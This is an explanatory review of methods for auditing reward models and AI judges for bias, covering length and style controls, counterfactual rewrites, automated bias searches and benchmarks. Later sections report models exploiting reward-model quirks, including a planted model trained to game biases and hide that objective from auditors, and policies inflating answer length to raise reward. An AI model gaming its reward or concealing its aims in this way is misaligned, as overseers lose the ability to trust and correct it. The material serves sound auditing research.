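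Taylor and colleagues showed how strong such a taste can be by using the LAION predictor to score 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or higher, compared with 2,151 of 4,602 cityscapes. Only one of 762 works by Picasso passed the 6.5 threshold, compared with 208 of 214 by the painter Edouard Cortès. Among almost 250,000 images from New York's Metropolitan Museum, no work from the Islamic, Egyptian or African collections passed. Many of the images from those collections are photographs of objects, which the predictor tends to score below paintings, so culture isn't the only possible explanation.

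### When a liking for prettier pictures is a bias

Pick-a-Pic asked people which picture they preferred. If they prefer pictures with attractive faces, PickScore should give those pictures higher scores, because its designers wanted to measure preference. The same preference is an error in a score meant to measure fidelity, or on a leaderboard that readers take as a ranking of technical quality.

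Mannering and colleagues propose that scores should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. This is easy to accept when the prompt asks for an unattractive face, since any reasonable target includes giving users what they asked for. It is more debatable for "a photo of a face", because many users would probably be happier with a good-looking one. The main argument for neutrality in that case is the effect on other people who see the pictures. Mannering and colleagues cite research linking exposure to idealised faces with dissatisfaction with one's own body, and the effect could be large if most generators produce the same kind of face.

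Someone who uses a reward model to improve a picture of a Black doctor expects the doctor to remain Black, and a preference for attractive pictures doesn't justify changing the doctor's race. It is harder to say who should appear when the prompt mentions only a doctor. Cai and colleagues use an even split between groups as a diagnostic baseline, but say they aren't claiming that it is the right distribution.

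The score's effect also depends on when developers apply it. A user can still ask a tuned generator for an abstract painting, even if the reward model has made it less likely to produce one. But if developers use the score to filter training data, the generator may be trained on too few abstract paintings to make a good one.

### Predicting one person's taste

A reward model could predict what a particular person will like instead of giving a single score meant to represent everyone's taste. For PAMELA, Maerten and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 AI-generated pictures from around 200 people, with 15 people rating each picture. Their model's inputs are the picture, its prompt, the rater's demographic details and a set of learned numbers representing that rater's taste. For a new user, the model uses their ratings of 15 pictures to find the five most similar people in the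 training data, then blends those people's numbers.

When predicting which of two pictures a new user would rate higher, PAMELA was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3 and 51.1% for the LAION predictor. Some of its small lead over HPSv3 may come from training on pictures and ratings from the same collection as the test, rather than from personalisation. A harder test used only pairs on which two users disagreed, so a model that gives everyone the same score would be right exactly half the time. PAMELA was right 61.4% of the time for people in its training data but only 55.2% for new users.

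The researchers also used the scores to improve pictures. A language model rewrote each prompt 20 times per round, and the highest-scoring version went into the next round. Six people from the training data then compared the results without knowing how they had been made. They made 7,650 comparisons covering 18 prompts.

| | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Optimised with PAMELA for the person judging | 1065 |
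| Optimised with PAMELA for someone else | 1038 |
| Not optimised | 1016 |
| Optimised with HPSv3 | 959 |
| Optimised with Q-Align, another general scorer | 922 |

People preferred the original pictures to those optimised for either of the two general scorers, which is evidence of over-optimisation. They chose the original over the HPSv3 version about 58% of the time. They chose the picture optimised for them over one optimised for someone else only about 54% of the time, so nearly half of PAMELA's gain over the original didn't depend on whose taste it was optimised for. There were six judges, all of whom had helped train the model, so it's unclear how well PAMELA would work for other people.

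Maerten and colleagues describe the pictures optimised with the general scorers as oversaturated, with a generic "AI look". When they optimised pictures for different age groups, the versions for younger people had stronger colours. They conclude that general reward models give saturated pictures higher scores because the models have learned the taste of whichever group supplied most of the ratings. That could be right, but the evidence is a handful of example pictures, and they didn't check the ages of the raters behind HPSv3 or Q-Align. A reward model could also have learned to favour strong colours because they were more common in the better pictures it was trained on, whoever did the rating.

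## Testing an evaluator for a suspected bias

An auditor who suspects that a reward model favours long answers needs a test that separates length from quality, since long answers may score higher because they are better. The auditor also needs people's judgements of the same answers to compare with the model's scores.

### Stating the target and naming the feature

The auditor should start by writing down what the evaluator ought to measure. If the target is usefulness to the person who asked, the raters whose judgments serve as the standard need instructions to judge usefulness, and enough time and information to do so. Judgments from raters who can't check facts are a poor standard for factual accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested crowdworkers, experts and language models on deliberately flawed answers and found a worrying bias in how they judged answers with factual errors.

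The feature being tested needs a precise definition. "Length" could mean extra detail or padding, and an evaluator may treat the two differently. Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models marked down padded maths solutions but still tended to score longer answers higher on a broad benchmark. Fixing the definition before scoring also stops an auditor from trying several definitions and reporting the one with the largest effect.

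### Adjusting existing answers for length and style

Testing an evaluator on a dataset that already exists takes the least work. *Rufus-Air* scored several preference datasets with its reward model, and the dataset with by far the longest answers got high scores for both its preferred and its rejected answers. The reward model could favor longer answers, or the answers in that dataset could be good.

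Regression tries to separate the two. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted the judge's choices with

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, Δ is the difference in length and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term accounts for how hard each instruction x is for the baseline. The tanh function flattens out, so very large differences in length add little. To get a length-controlled win rate, the researchers set Δ to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. If θ and ψ are zero and φ is 1, a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer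 wins 68% of the time, but its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

They tested the method by telling models to be concise or verbose. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the adjustment and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The adjustment also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models (rank correlation, p = 0.07). Arena's ranking did not yet control for length. If its voters had favored length as much as the judge did, adjusting for length would probably have lowered the correlation, so the judge's bias toward length seems to have been stronger than the voters'.

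Chatbot Arena introduced its own control for style in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression that produces the ranking: length, headers, bold text and lists. They divided each difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so a 20-token difference counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. Length had by far the largest effect of the four. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later extended the controls to emoji and sentiment.

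These adjustments can mislead when something the regression leaves out affects both style and quality. Li and colleagues give the example of a worked explanation, which makes an answer longer and may also make it more accurate. The regression attributes part of that benefit to length and removes it. The method also needs each model to have produced both long and short answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If a model always writes at length, its data can't show how its short answers would have fared.

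A developer could also exploit the adjustment by truncating answers that a model would get wrong anyway. The regression would then attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues shrink the length coefficient slightly to discourage this.

### Changing one feature at a time

A *counterfactual pair* is two outputs that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. If the evaluator scores one higher, that feature is the likely reason. Auditors usually make these pairs by asking a language model to rewrite an answer with one change, such as making it longer, and to keep everything else the same.

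Language models don't follow that instruction exactly. They tend to correct spelling and tidy the formatting whatever the instruction. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed how much this can distort a result by adding typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each review so that its first letter changed from a vowel to a consonant or the reverse. A reward model should not care about the first letter. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr":

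| | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel | Yes | No | Yes |
| Typos | Many | None | None |
| Reward | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |

The two rewrites, both free of typos, have the same score, which correctly shows that beginning with a vowel has no effect. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly show a two-point penalty for the vowel, because the typos in the original account for the whole difference.

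That is the method in *RATE*. For an answer y that has the feature, let y⁻ be the rewrite without it and y⁻⁺ the rewrite of y⁻ that puts the feature back. For an answer that lacks the feature, y⁺ adds it and y⁺⁻ takes it out again. The estimated effect is the average over all answers of

$$r(y^{-+}) - r(y^{-}) \quad\text{or}\quad r(y^{+}) - r(y^{+-})$$

As the researchers added typos to more of the words, the estimate from single rewrites and the plain difference in averages both moved further from zero. The estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

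Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on whether it adds or removes the feature, and their effect on the score must simply add to the feature's own effect. The first assumption is plausible for typos, which GPT-4o corrects in either direction. It is less plausible for length, because a rewriter may add facts to lengthen an answer and drop them to shorten it. The two versions then differ in information as well as length, and rewriting twice doesn't cancel that difference.

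On several leading reward models, the estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than the simple differences in average score. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of poor measurement. They also found that a reward model designed to reduce length bias had improved less than it appeared to, and may have started to penalise complexity. But even a small effect of length on the score can be a bias if people prefer the shorter answer, and the method includes no human judgements.

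### Scoring the pairs and reporting uncertainty

Suppose an auditor makes 200 pairs of answers, each from a different prompt. A reward model scores the longer answer higher in 130 pairs (65%, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 72%), and careful raters prefer it in 90 (45%, with a 95% interval of about 38% to 52%).

The model chooses longer answers more often than the raters do, by 20 percentage points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Because both judged the same pairs, the gap's margin of error depends on how many pairs they disagreed on, which could be anywhere from 40 to 180. The interval for the gap is about 14 to 26 points with 40 disagreements and about 7 to 33 with 180, so it excludes zero in either case. If usefulness is the target and the raters judged it well, the model is biased towards the longer answers.

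The raters' interval includes 50%, so the result doesn't show that they dislike length. The model's 65% isn't evidence of bias by itself either. If the raters had also chosen the longer answer in 130 pairs, there would be no sign of a systematic difference, though the model could still be wrong about many individual pairs. If the longer versions also contain more information, the model may be responding to that.

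The rates also don't show how much the scores differ, which matters for reinforcement learning but not for best-of-N sampling. Auditors should therefore report the average difference in score along with the rate.

Two hundred pairs are enough to detect a 20-point gap but not a small one. Narrowing the model's interval to three points either way would take nearly 1,000 pairs. If the 200 pairs had come from only 20 prompts, the uncertainty would be larger than these intervals, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

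### Five features, judged by models and people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the whole procedure to test the effects of length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 prompts for each. The sycophancy prompts were opinions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", the vagueness prompts were questions about language research, and the rest were ordinary questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The two rewrites formed the pair, as in *RATE*.

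Four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, scored the pairs. For every feature except vagueness, three paid raters from the United States or Britain judged each pair by majority vote. Judging vagueness needed expertise, so the researchers, who knew what the study was testing, judged those pairs themselves.

The *skew* that the paper reports for each feature is the share of pairs in which the evaluator preferred the exaggerated version, not the departure from an even split. An unbiased evaluator's skew should therefore match the share of pairs in which humans preferred that version, which need not be 50%.

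| | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the longer version | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Chose the version with more jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Chose the version with more structure | 89.5% | About the same |

The reward models chose plain language slightly more often than jargon, but people rejected jargon far more often than the models did, so the models are biased towards jargon only relative to people. The models preferred structure much more strongly, but people did too, so by this standard that preference isn't a bias. An auditor who looked only at the models' rates would have wrongly concluded that they were more biased towards structure than towards jargon.

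The percentages fit the 89 length pairs and 91 jargon pairs that remained after the researchers dropped ties and three-way splits. With so few pairs, each gap of about 26 points has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, so both gaps are clearly real but their sizes are uncertain.

An evaluator can also favor a feature about as often as people do and still disagree with them on individual pairs. The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, yet contradicted the majority on 40.6% of those pairs, and on more than 50% of the pairs testing jargon. A model that chose jargon 47.5% of the time regardless of the raters' views would have disagreed with them on about 49% of pairs, so there is no sign that the reward models could tell when people would find jargon acceptable.

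Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human labels. The published agreement rate for length implies that all three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs. Random errors by the raters push their overall rate towards 50%, which would make the true gap for length larger than the measured one. But these errors also create disagreements on individual pairs that the model did not cause. The gap between the two rates is therefore the safer measure of bias.

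It is less certain that length itself caused the length result. The paper's example lengthens a short answer about exercise by recommending 30 minutes a day and mentioning cortisol, which also adds claims and technical language. It is also unclear how the researchers made the structure pairs, because the published prompt for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery, presumably by mistake. But models and people judged the same pairs, so they valued the changes differently, whatever those changes were.

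The jargon gap probably comes from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, when only one answer used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. In ordinary data, jargon may accompany expertise. The test removed much of that advantage, and people's preference changed more than the models' did. The researchers also tested three AI judges, which chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

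### What general benchmarks measure

Developers choosing a reward model tend to look at its accuracy on a general benchmark. The original RewardBench gives a reward model one good and one bad answer to each prompt and counts how often the good one scores higher. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on this benchmark as nearly saturated.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. Five sets of prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic. For each of these prompts, the reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. A sixth set has prompts with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The model should score every right answer above every wrong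 one, without strongly favouring, say, red over green.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score in the paper, 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions. More recent figures vary widely. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) gives 48.7% and 61.4% for two versions of RM-R1-7B, a reward model that reasons before judging. *R-Align* (2026) gives 87.9% for Qwen3-14B used as a judge, although the model seems to have compared answers two at a time, which is easier.

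*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the three-style test that Wang and colleagues used, comes closer to a test for bias. It is built from 1,327 prompts and divides its comparisons into three levels of difficulty. In easy comparisons, the right answer has the more elaborate style. In normal ones, both answers have the same style, and in hard ones, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

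| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

Skywork's model and Nemotron have almost the same average, but the gap between easy and hard scores is 42 points for Skywork's model and 25 for Nemotron. SOLAR instead favours plain answers. All three models date from 2024 or earlier. The two versions of RM-R1-7B are 13 points apart on RewardBench 2, but *Beyond Length Scaling* reports nearly equal averages for them on this test, 76.6% and 75.1%.

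An evaluator can score highly and still have a large bias, because the bias lowers its accuracy only on questions where it favours the wrong answer. If 10 of 100 questions are like this, a model that fails all ten can still score 90%. The Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 appears to be the one that lost 27 points of accuracy in Fein and colleagues' test when the correct answer was hedged.

Bharadwaj and colleagues saw the same insensitivity from the other side. When they retrained reward models to dislike vague answers, the rate of choosing them fell by about 30 points, while average RewardBench scores hardly changed. (A lower rate on the targeted feature doesn't prove that the correction worked, since the bias may have moved elsewhere.)

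### Predicting the trained policy

Benchmark accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N sampling fairly well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers from one language model, on tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87.

Reinforcement learning is less predictable. The same team trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Very low-scoring reward models produced poor policies, but scores anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% led to policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had started from a different version of the language model than the policy, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of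 using the model itself.

Other studies found similar results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse trained policies. In *R-Align*, the judges Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B performed about equally well on benchmarks. The researchers trained a policy against each, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On independent tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

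*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score by writing longer answers, while the length of answers stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The paper concluded that a reward model's vulnerability to this kind of exploitation mattered more than its score on the RewardBench benchmark.

A narrow test may predict a narrow outcome better than a broad test does. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on a benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. RM-Bench's designers found that policies depended less on style when trained with reward models that were more accurate on hard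 chat comparisons. However, they tested this with only four reward models, and the broader correlation between RM-Bench scores and policy performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07).

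## Searching for biases nobody suspected

Counterfactual pairs help only once someone has thought of a feature to test. Few auditors would think to check whether a reward model gives higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, scores such answers more than a point higher on average when the questions are about politics.

### Letting a language model propose the features

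Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, discovered this by having language models do the guessing. They looked for features that raise the reward model's score but that a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, considers a change for the worse. The search covers one topic at a time:

1. Six language models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
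2. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt, along with their scores, and proposes features that set them apart. The researchers reverse the scores, so the answers with the highest rewards look like the worst ones. This steers the proposals towards faults.
3. A language model rewrites answers to add a proposed feature, changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both versions and the judge picks the better one.
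4. The search drops the weakest candidates, meaning those that lower the reward or that the judge prefers. It keeps those that best combine a large gain in reward with a low win rate from the judge.
5. A language model proposes four variations on each surviving feature, and the candidates go through steps 3 and 4 again.

The main search started with 64 features per topic and ran for five rounds. The researchers then tested the remaining features on new prompts with three different rewriting models, and counted an effect only if it appeared with at least two of them.

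The search covered 20 topics and yielded 17 candidates, from seven of them. For ten of the candidates, both the gain in reward and the judge's dislike were statistically significant. The table shows five of these ten, with the range across the three rewriting models.

| Added feature | Topic | Change in reward | Judge preferred the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three spaces between words | Opinions on politics | +1.0 to +1.3 | 2% |
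| A quotation from a named official or agency, with no source | Made-up events | +1.1 to +1.3 | 8% to 18% |
| A claim to learn continuously from conversations | The model's own consciousness | +0.6 to +1.0 | 11% to 12% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | Conspiracy theories | +2.5 to +3.2 | 17% to 26% |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical behaviour | +0.1 to +1.9 | 21% to 57% |

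The quotations are a form of hallucination. In one pair, a user asks whether an update to a video game secretly let console and PC players play together. The original answer is that the model can't verify this. The rewriting model adds a made-up quotation from the game's developer.

Wang and colleagues then tested triple spacing on all 20 topics. It clearly raised the reward on 11 of them, including conspiracy theories (+2.4), and clearly lowered it on seven, including workplace emails (−3.7) and Python debugging (−2.2). The average over all 20 was 0.07, so an auditor who pooled the topics would have found almost no effect.

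Some of the other findings may partly reflect a preference for longer answers. In the published examples, several of the original answers are bare refusals such as "I can't help with that", and adding almost any sentence makes them longer and less abrupt. Triple spacing adds no words, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

The researchers also point out that a policy may never learn some of these biases, because its outputs rarely have the feature. Suppose a starting policy uses triple spacing in one answer out of a million, and the reward gap is 1.16 points. By the formula for the best policy, training at β = 0.5 would raise the rate to about one in 100,000, which nobody would notice. At β = 0.1, the rate would be about one in ten.

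### What the search can miss

Proposing variations over several rounds is more complicated than proposing many features at once and keeping the best, a flat version of best-of-N. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches, with 320 candidates per topic in each case. They added up the gains in reward from the features that each search found, with a discount for features that resembled one already counted:

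$$\sum_i R_i\,\bigl(1-\max_{j<i} s_{ij}\bigr)$$

Here the features are sorted from highest to lowest R, the average gain in reward, and s is the similarity between two features' descriptions. Five rounds with four variations per feature did best overall, followed by three rounds with eight variations, and the flat search came last. Because the researchers ran each version just once and only six topics produced features that passed the final filter, they call for more runs before drawing firm conclusions.

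One plausible reason for the advantage is that the first proposals come from sampled answers, so they can only describe features that some of those answers have. None of the sampled answers used triple spacing, so it probably came up as a variation in a later round.

The researchers planted biases to estimate how much the search overlooks. They used one reward model as both the model under test and the judge. When an answer had a chosen feature, they added a fixed amount to its score from the model under test and subtracted the same amount from its score from the judge, then added random noise to both. The features were an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. They then checked whether the language model proposed the planted feature.

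The language model often proposed the planted feature, even when the noise was much larger than the planted bias. It did best when a good share of the answers had the feature and a good share lacked it. Each estimate rests on only ten attempts, though. Lists, headers and "Sure" are also well-known chatbot habits, so the model might have suggested them under heavy noise without learning anything from the scores. The researchers conclude that it doesn't strictly propose features that separate high scores from low ones. The test therefore gives some assurance about common biases but little about strange ones. It also covers only the first set of proposals, not the later rounds.

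### Scoring every possible word

When answers are very short, an auditor can test every possible one instead of relying on proposals. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), researchers used each of ten open reward models to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The resulting rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer.

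Christian and colleagues later used the same exhaustive scoring to compare reward models built on Llama and Gemma, which led to their finding about freedom and love. They published their code and the reward models they trained, so other auditors can repeat the search.

The method covers every possible answer only when answers are limited to one token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are already ten billion possible two-token answers. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, also question how far the results extend to the prompts people really use. And to identify a bias, someone still has to read the ranking and decide which placements are wrong.

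### Finding the features that drive raters' choices

Movva and colleagues search the comparisons for the source of a bias before anyone fits a reward model to them. They convert the two answers in each pair to *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. They then train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that describes each difference using only a few features from a fixed set. With 32 features per dataset and about four active in a typical pair, the features are usually specific enough to interpret.

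A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the answers. To check the description, another language model uses it to label 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate with its measured strength. Finally, they estimate how the feature relates to raters' choices:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\ell)$$

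Here z is how much more of feature j answer A has, and ℓ is the difference in length. (This β is a regression coefficient, unrelated to the KL penalty.) Averaged over seven datasets, the features captured about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing.

The table gives some of the results, as changes in an answer's win rate after controlling for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
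|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
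| Community Alignment | Stays optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |

Raters for HH-RLHF preferred answers that refused harmful requests, while Chatbot Arena's voters disfavored refusals more than any other feature. When the researchers read the Arena pairs in which this feature was strongest, they found that voters had preferred unsafe answers to correct refusals of toxic requests. They reversed the labels on 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9%, well below chance, to 46.2%. Developers often mix preference datasets, and combining these two would produce contradictory evidence about refusals.

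Judging by the example pairs, Community Alignment's annotators seem to have rejected answers that brought up sustainability when the user hadn't asked about it. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely cause, since three-quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. They were probably right to reject those answers, but a reward model could learn to mark down sustainability even when a user does ask about it.

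The method also shows which preferences a dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the AI answers mostly differ in tone and in whether they engage with the question. In Community Alignment, they differ more in what they recommend, probably because its designers had prompted for diverse values. Developers can check this before paying for any labels, since the check needs only the answers.

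The features only correlate with raters' choices, so they may not be what raters responded to. But a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal. A more serious gap is that Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively right answers, such as those in maths and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Their method would probably miss a preference for confident mistakes.

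### Explaining one choice at a time

*RewardExplainer* trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. The explainer starts by imitating explanations from GPT-4o. It then proposes several behaviours that might account for each choice, and another language model edits the answers to test them. A behaviour passes if adding it to the lower-scoring answer raises that answer's score and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers that one's. The researchers then train the explainer with DPO, using behaviours that pass as the preferred examples and the rest as the rejected ones.

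After this training, 38% to 48% of the explainers' proposals passed both tests, depending on the explainer and the reward model, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. Most proposals failed, even from explainers trained to pass. Some failures may come from bad edits, but the result is a good reason to test a plausible explanation of a score before accepting it.

The team identified six suspected biases from 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. Padding, polished language and assertive wording are similar to biases that auditors already test for. Others include repeating the user's details back to them and mentioning related topics they hadn't asked about.

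The least familiar bias is a preference for precise-looking uncertainty. The paper's example adds a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" to the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy", though the question gives no basis for it. Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalise hedging. The two results so far come from different models, but if both hold for the same model, it would score an invented confidence level above an honest admission of doubt.

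To test whether knowing the six biases could help improve a reward model, the team retrained RM-Mistral-7B on pairs of answers in which the worse answer had one of them. Its accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so about 70% of the gain did not depend on targeting the biases. Targeting made more difference on JudgeBiasBench, where the targeted data raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5% and ordinary data raised it to 70.1%.

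### When the judge has the same bias

Wang and colleagues' search keeps a feature only if the reward model and the judge disagree about it, so it misses any bias they share. For example, the AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers far more often than people did. If the search had used one of those judges, it would have counted flattery as an improvement and discarded it.

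A judge can also make a reasonable preference look like a bias. When judging answers about conspiracy theories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually preferred those that didn't advise seeing a mental health professional. Many people would find that advice patronising, but some might find it considerate, and the judge's choices can't show how many people hold each view. The search only finds differences between two models, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it would work for any two, even if neither is better than the other.

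Human checks are fairly limited in this work. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to check the quality of the rewrites. They published randomly chosen pairs for readers to judge and advise auditors to inspect the surviving features and pairs by hand. For *RewardExplainer*, GPT-5.5 grouped the candidate biases and filtered them for behaviours that seemed unrelated to the quality of an answer. The researchers say they reviewed the AI-generated material themselves.

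Movva and colleagues did the most checking with people. They asked three outside researchers to rate 47 features that predicted raters' choices, and the researchers found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. The team also compared features with the explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices, which the method never had as input. In 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive ones. A language model judged the matches, so this check was only partly human. The result supports the claim that the features reflect people's stated reasons, but it doesn't show whether those reasons are good.

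### A game with a known answer

If researchers plant a bias themselves, they can check without a judge whether an auditor has found it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such an exercise with a complete language model. The organisers first trained the model on invented documents about biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams had to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing how it had been trained.

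The three teams that uncovered the hidden objective had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth, which failed, could only send it prompts. One failure is too little evidence to separate the effect of access from skill or luck, but the result matters for outside auditors, who often have no more access than the fourth team did.

Some techniques need only prompts. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes having the model write the user's side of a conversation as well as its own. The simulated user sometimes revealed things the assistant would not. This worked in 1.2% of samples. Asking the model to continue a third-person text about "the assistant" worked in 11.4%. At that rate, an auditor who drew 20 samples would have a 91% chance of seeing at least one revealing text.

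In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, so that anyone can practise on it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They trained it with DPO instead of reinforcement learning and, like Anthropic's researchers, left five of the biases described in the documents out of this stage. The model still exploited biases that this stage had never rewarded. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well.

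At that stage, when a user asked about its odd habits, the model still attributed them to biases in the reward models used to train it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained it to resist such questions, and confessions fell to nearly zero. The simulated user and the third-person text also stopped working, so their success in the original game may have depended on how thoroughly that model had learned to hide its objective.

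Looking inside the model was more promising. Using a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama, the researchers examined the 20 features that were most active just before the model's answers. One feature was active when the model recommended a film for no reason, added needless decimal places or exploited several of the other biases. It was also active when the model processed the documents describing those biases.

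But the researchers already knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so a team without that knowledge could easily have overlooked it. The researchers did not run a new auditing game to test this.

The planted model is also probably easier to audit than an ordinary chatbot, because it was trained on documents that named its biases and connected them to reward models. A chatbot trained against a biased reward model would normally not have seen such documents. It may have learned each habit separately, with no common objective to reveal and no single internal feature behind them all.

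## Correcting a bias and checking that it has not moved

Once an audit has found a bias, a developer can change the comparisons, the reward model, the score or the strength of optimisation. Changing the comparisons usually takes the most work, because the developer has to refit the reward model and then retrain the policy. The later remedies take less. But any of these changes can leave the policy worse than before, and the usual tests may not reveal it.

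### Changing the comparisons

The simplest way to remove a length imbalance is to discard comparisons that the longer answer won until longer answers win only half the time. If they won 60 out of 100, that means discarding 20. Balancing also prevents the reward model from using length to predict the winner. In the earlier example, the model's estimate of which answer was correct identified the winner in 55% of pairs, while length identified it in 60%. A model fitted to balanced data would have to rely on that estimate, so its accuracy on ordinary pairs would fall from 60% to 55%. Some loss of accuracy is therefore normal after balancing.

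Singhal and colleagues, who documented the length imbalance in open datasets, also tried balancing three of them. The table gives their results, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report them in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of length and score, before | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of length and score, after | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
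| Fall in reward model accuracy (points) | 8.9 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Simulated raters preferred the new policy to the ordinary one | Not reported | 57% | 44% |

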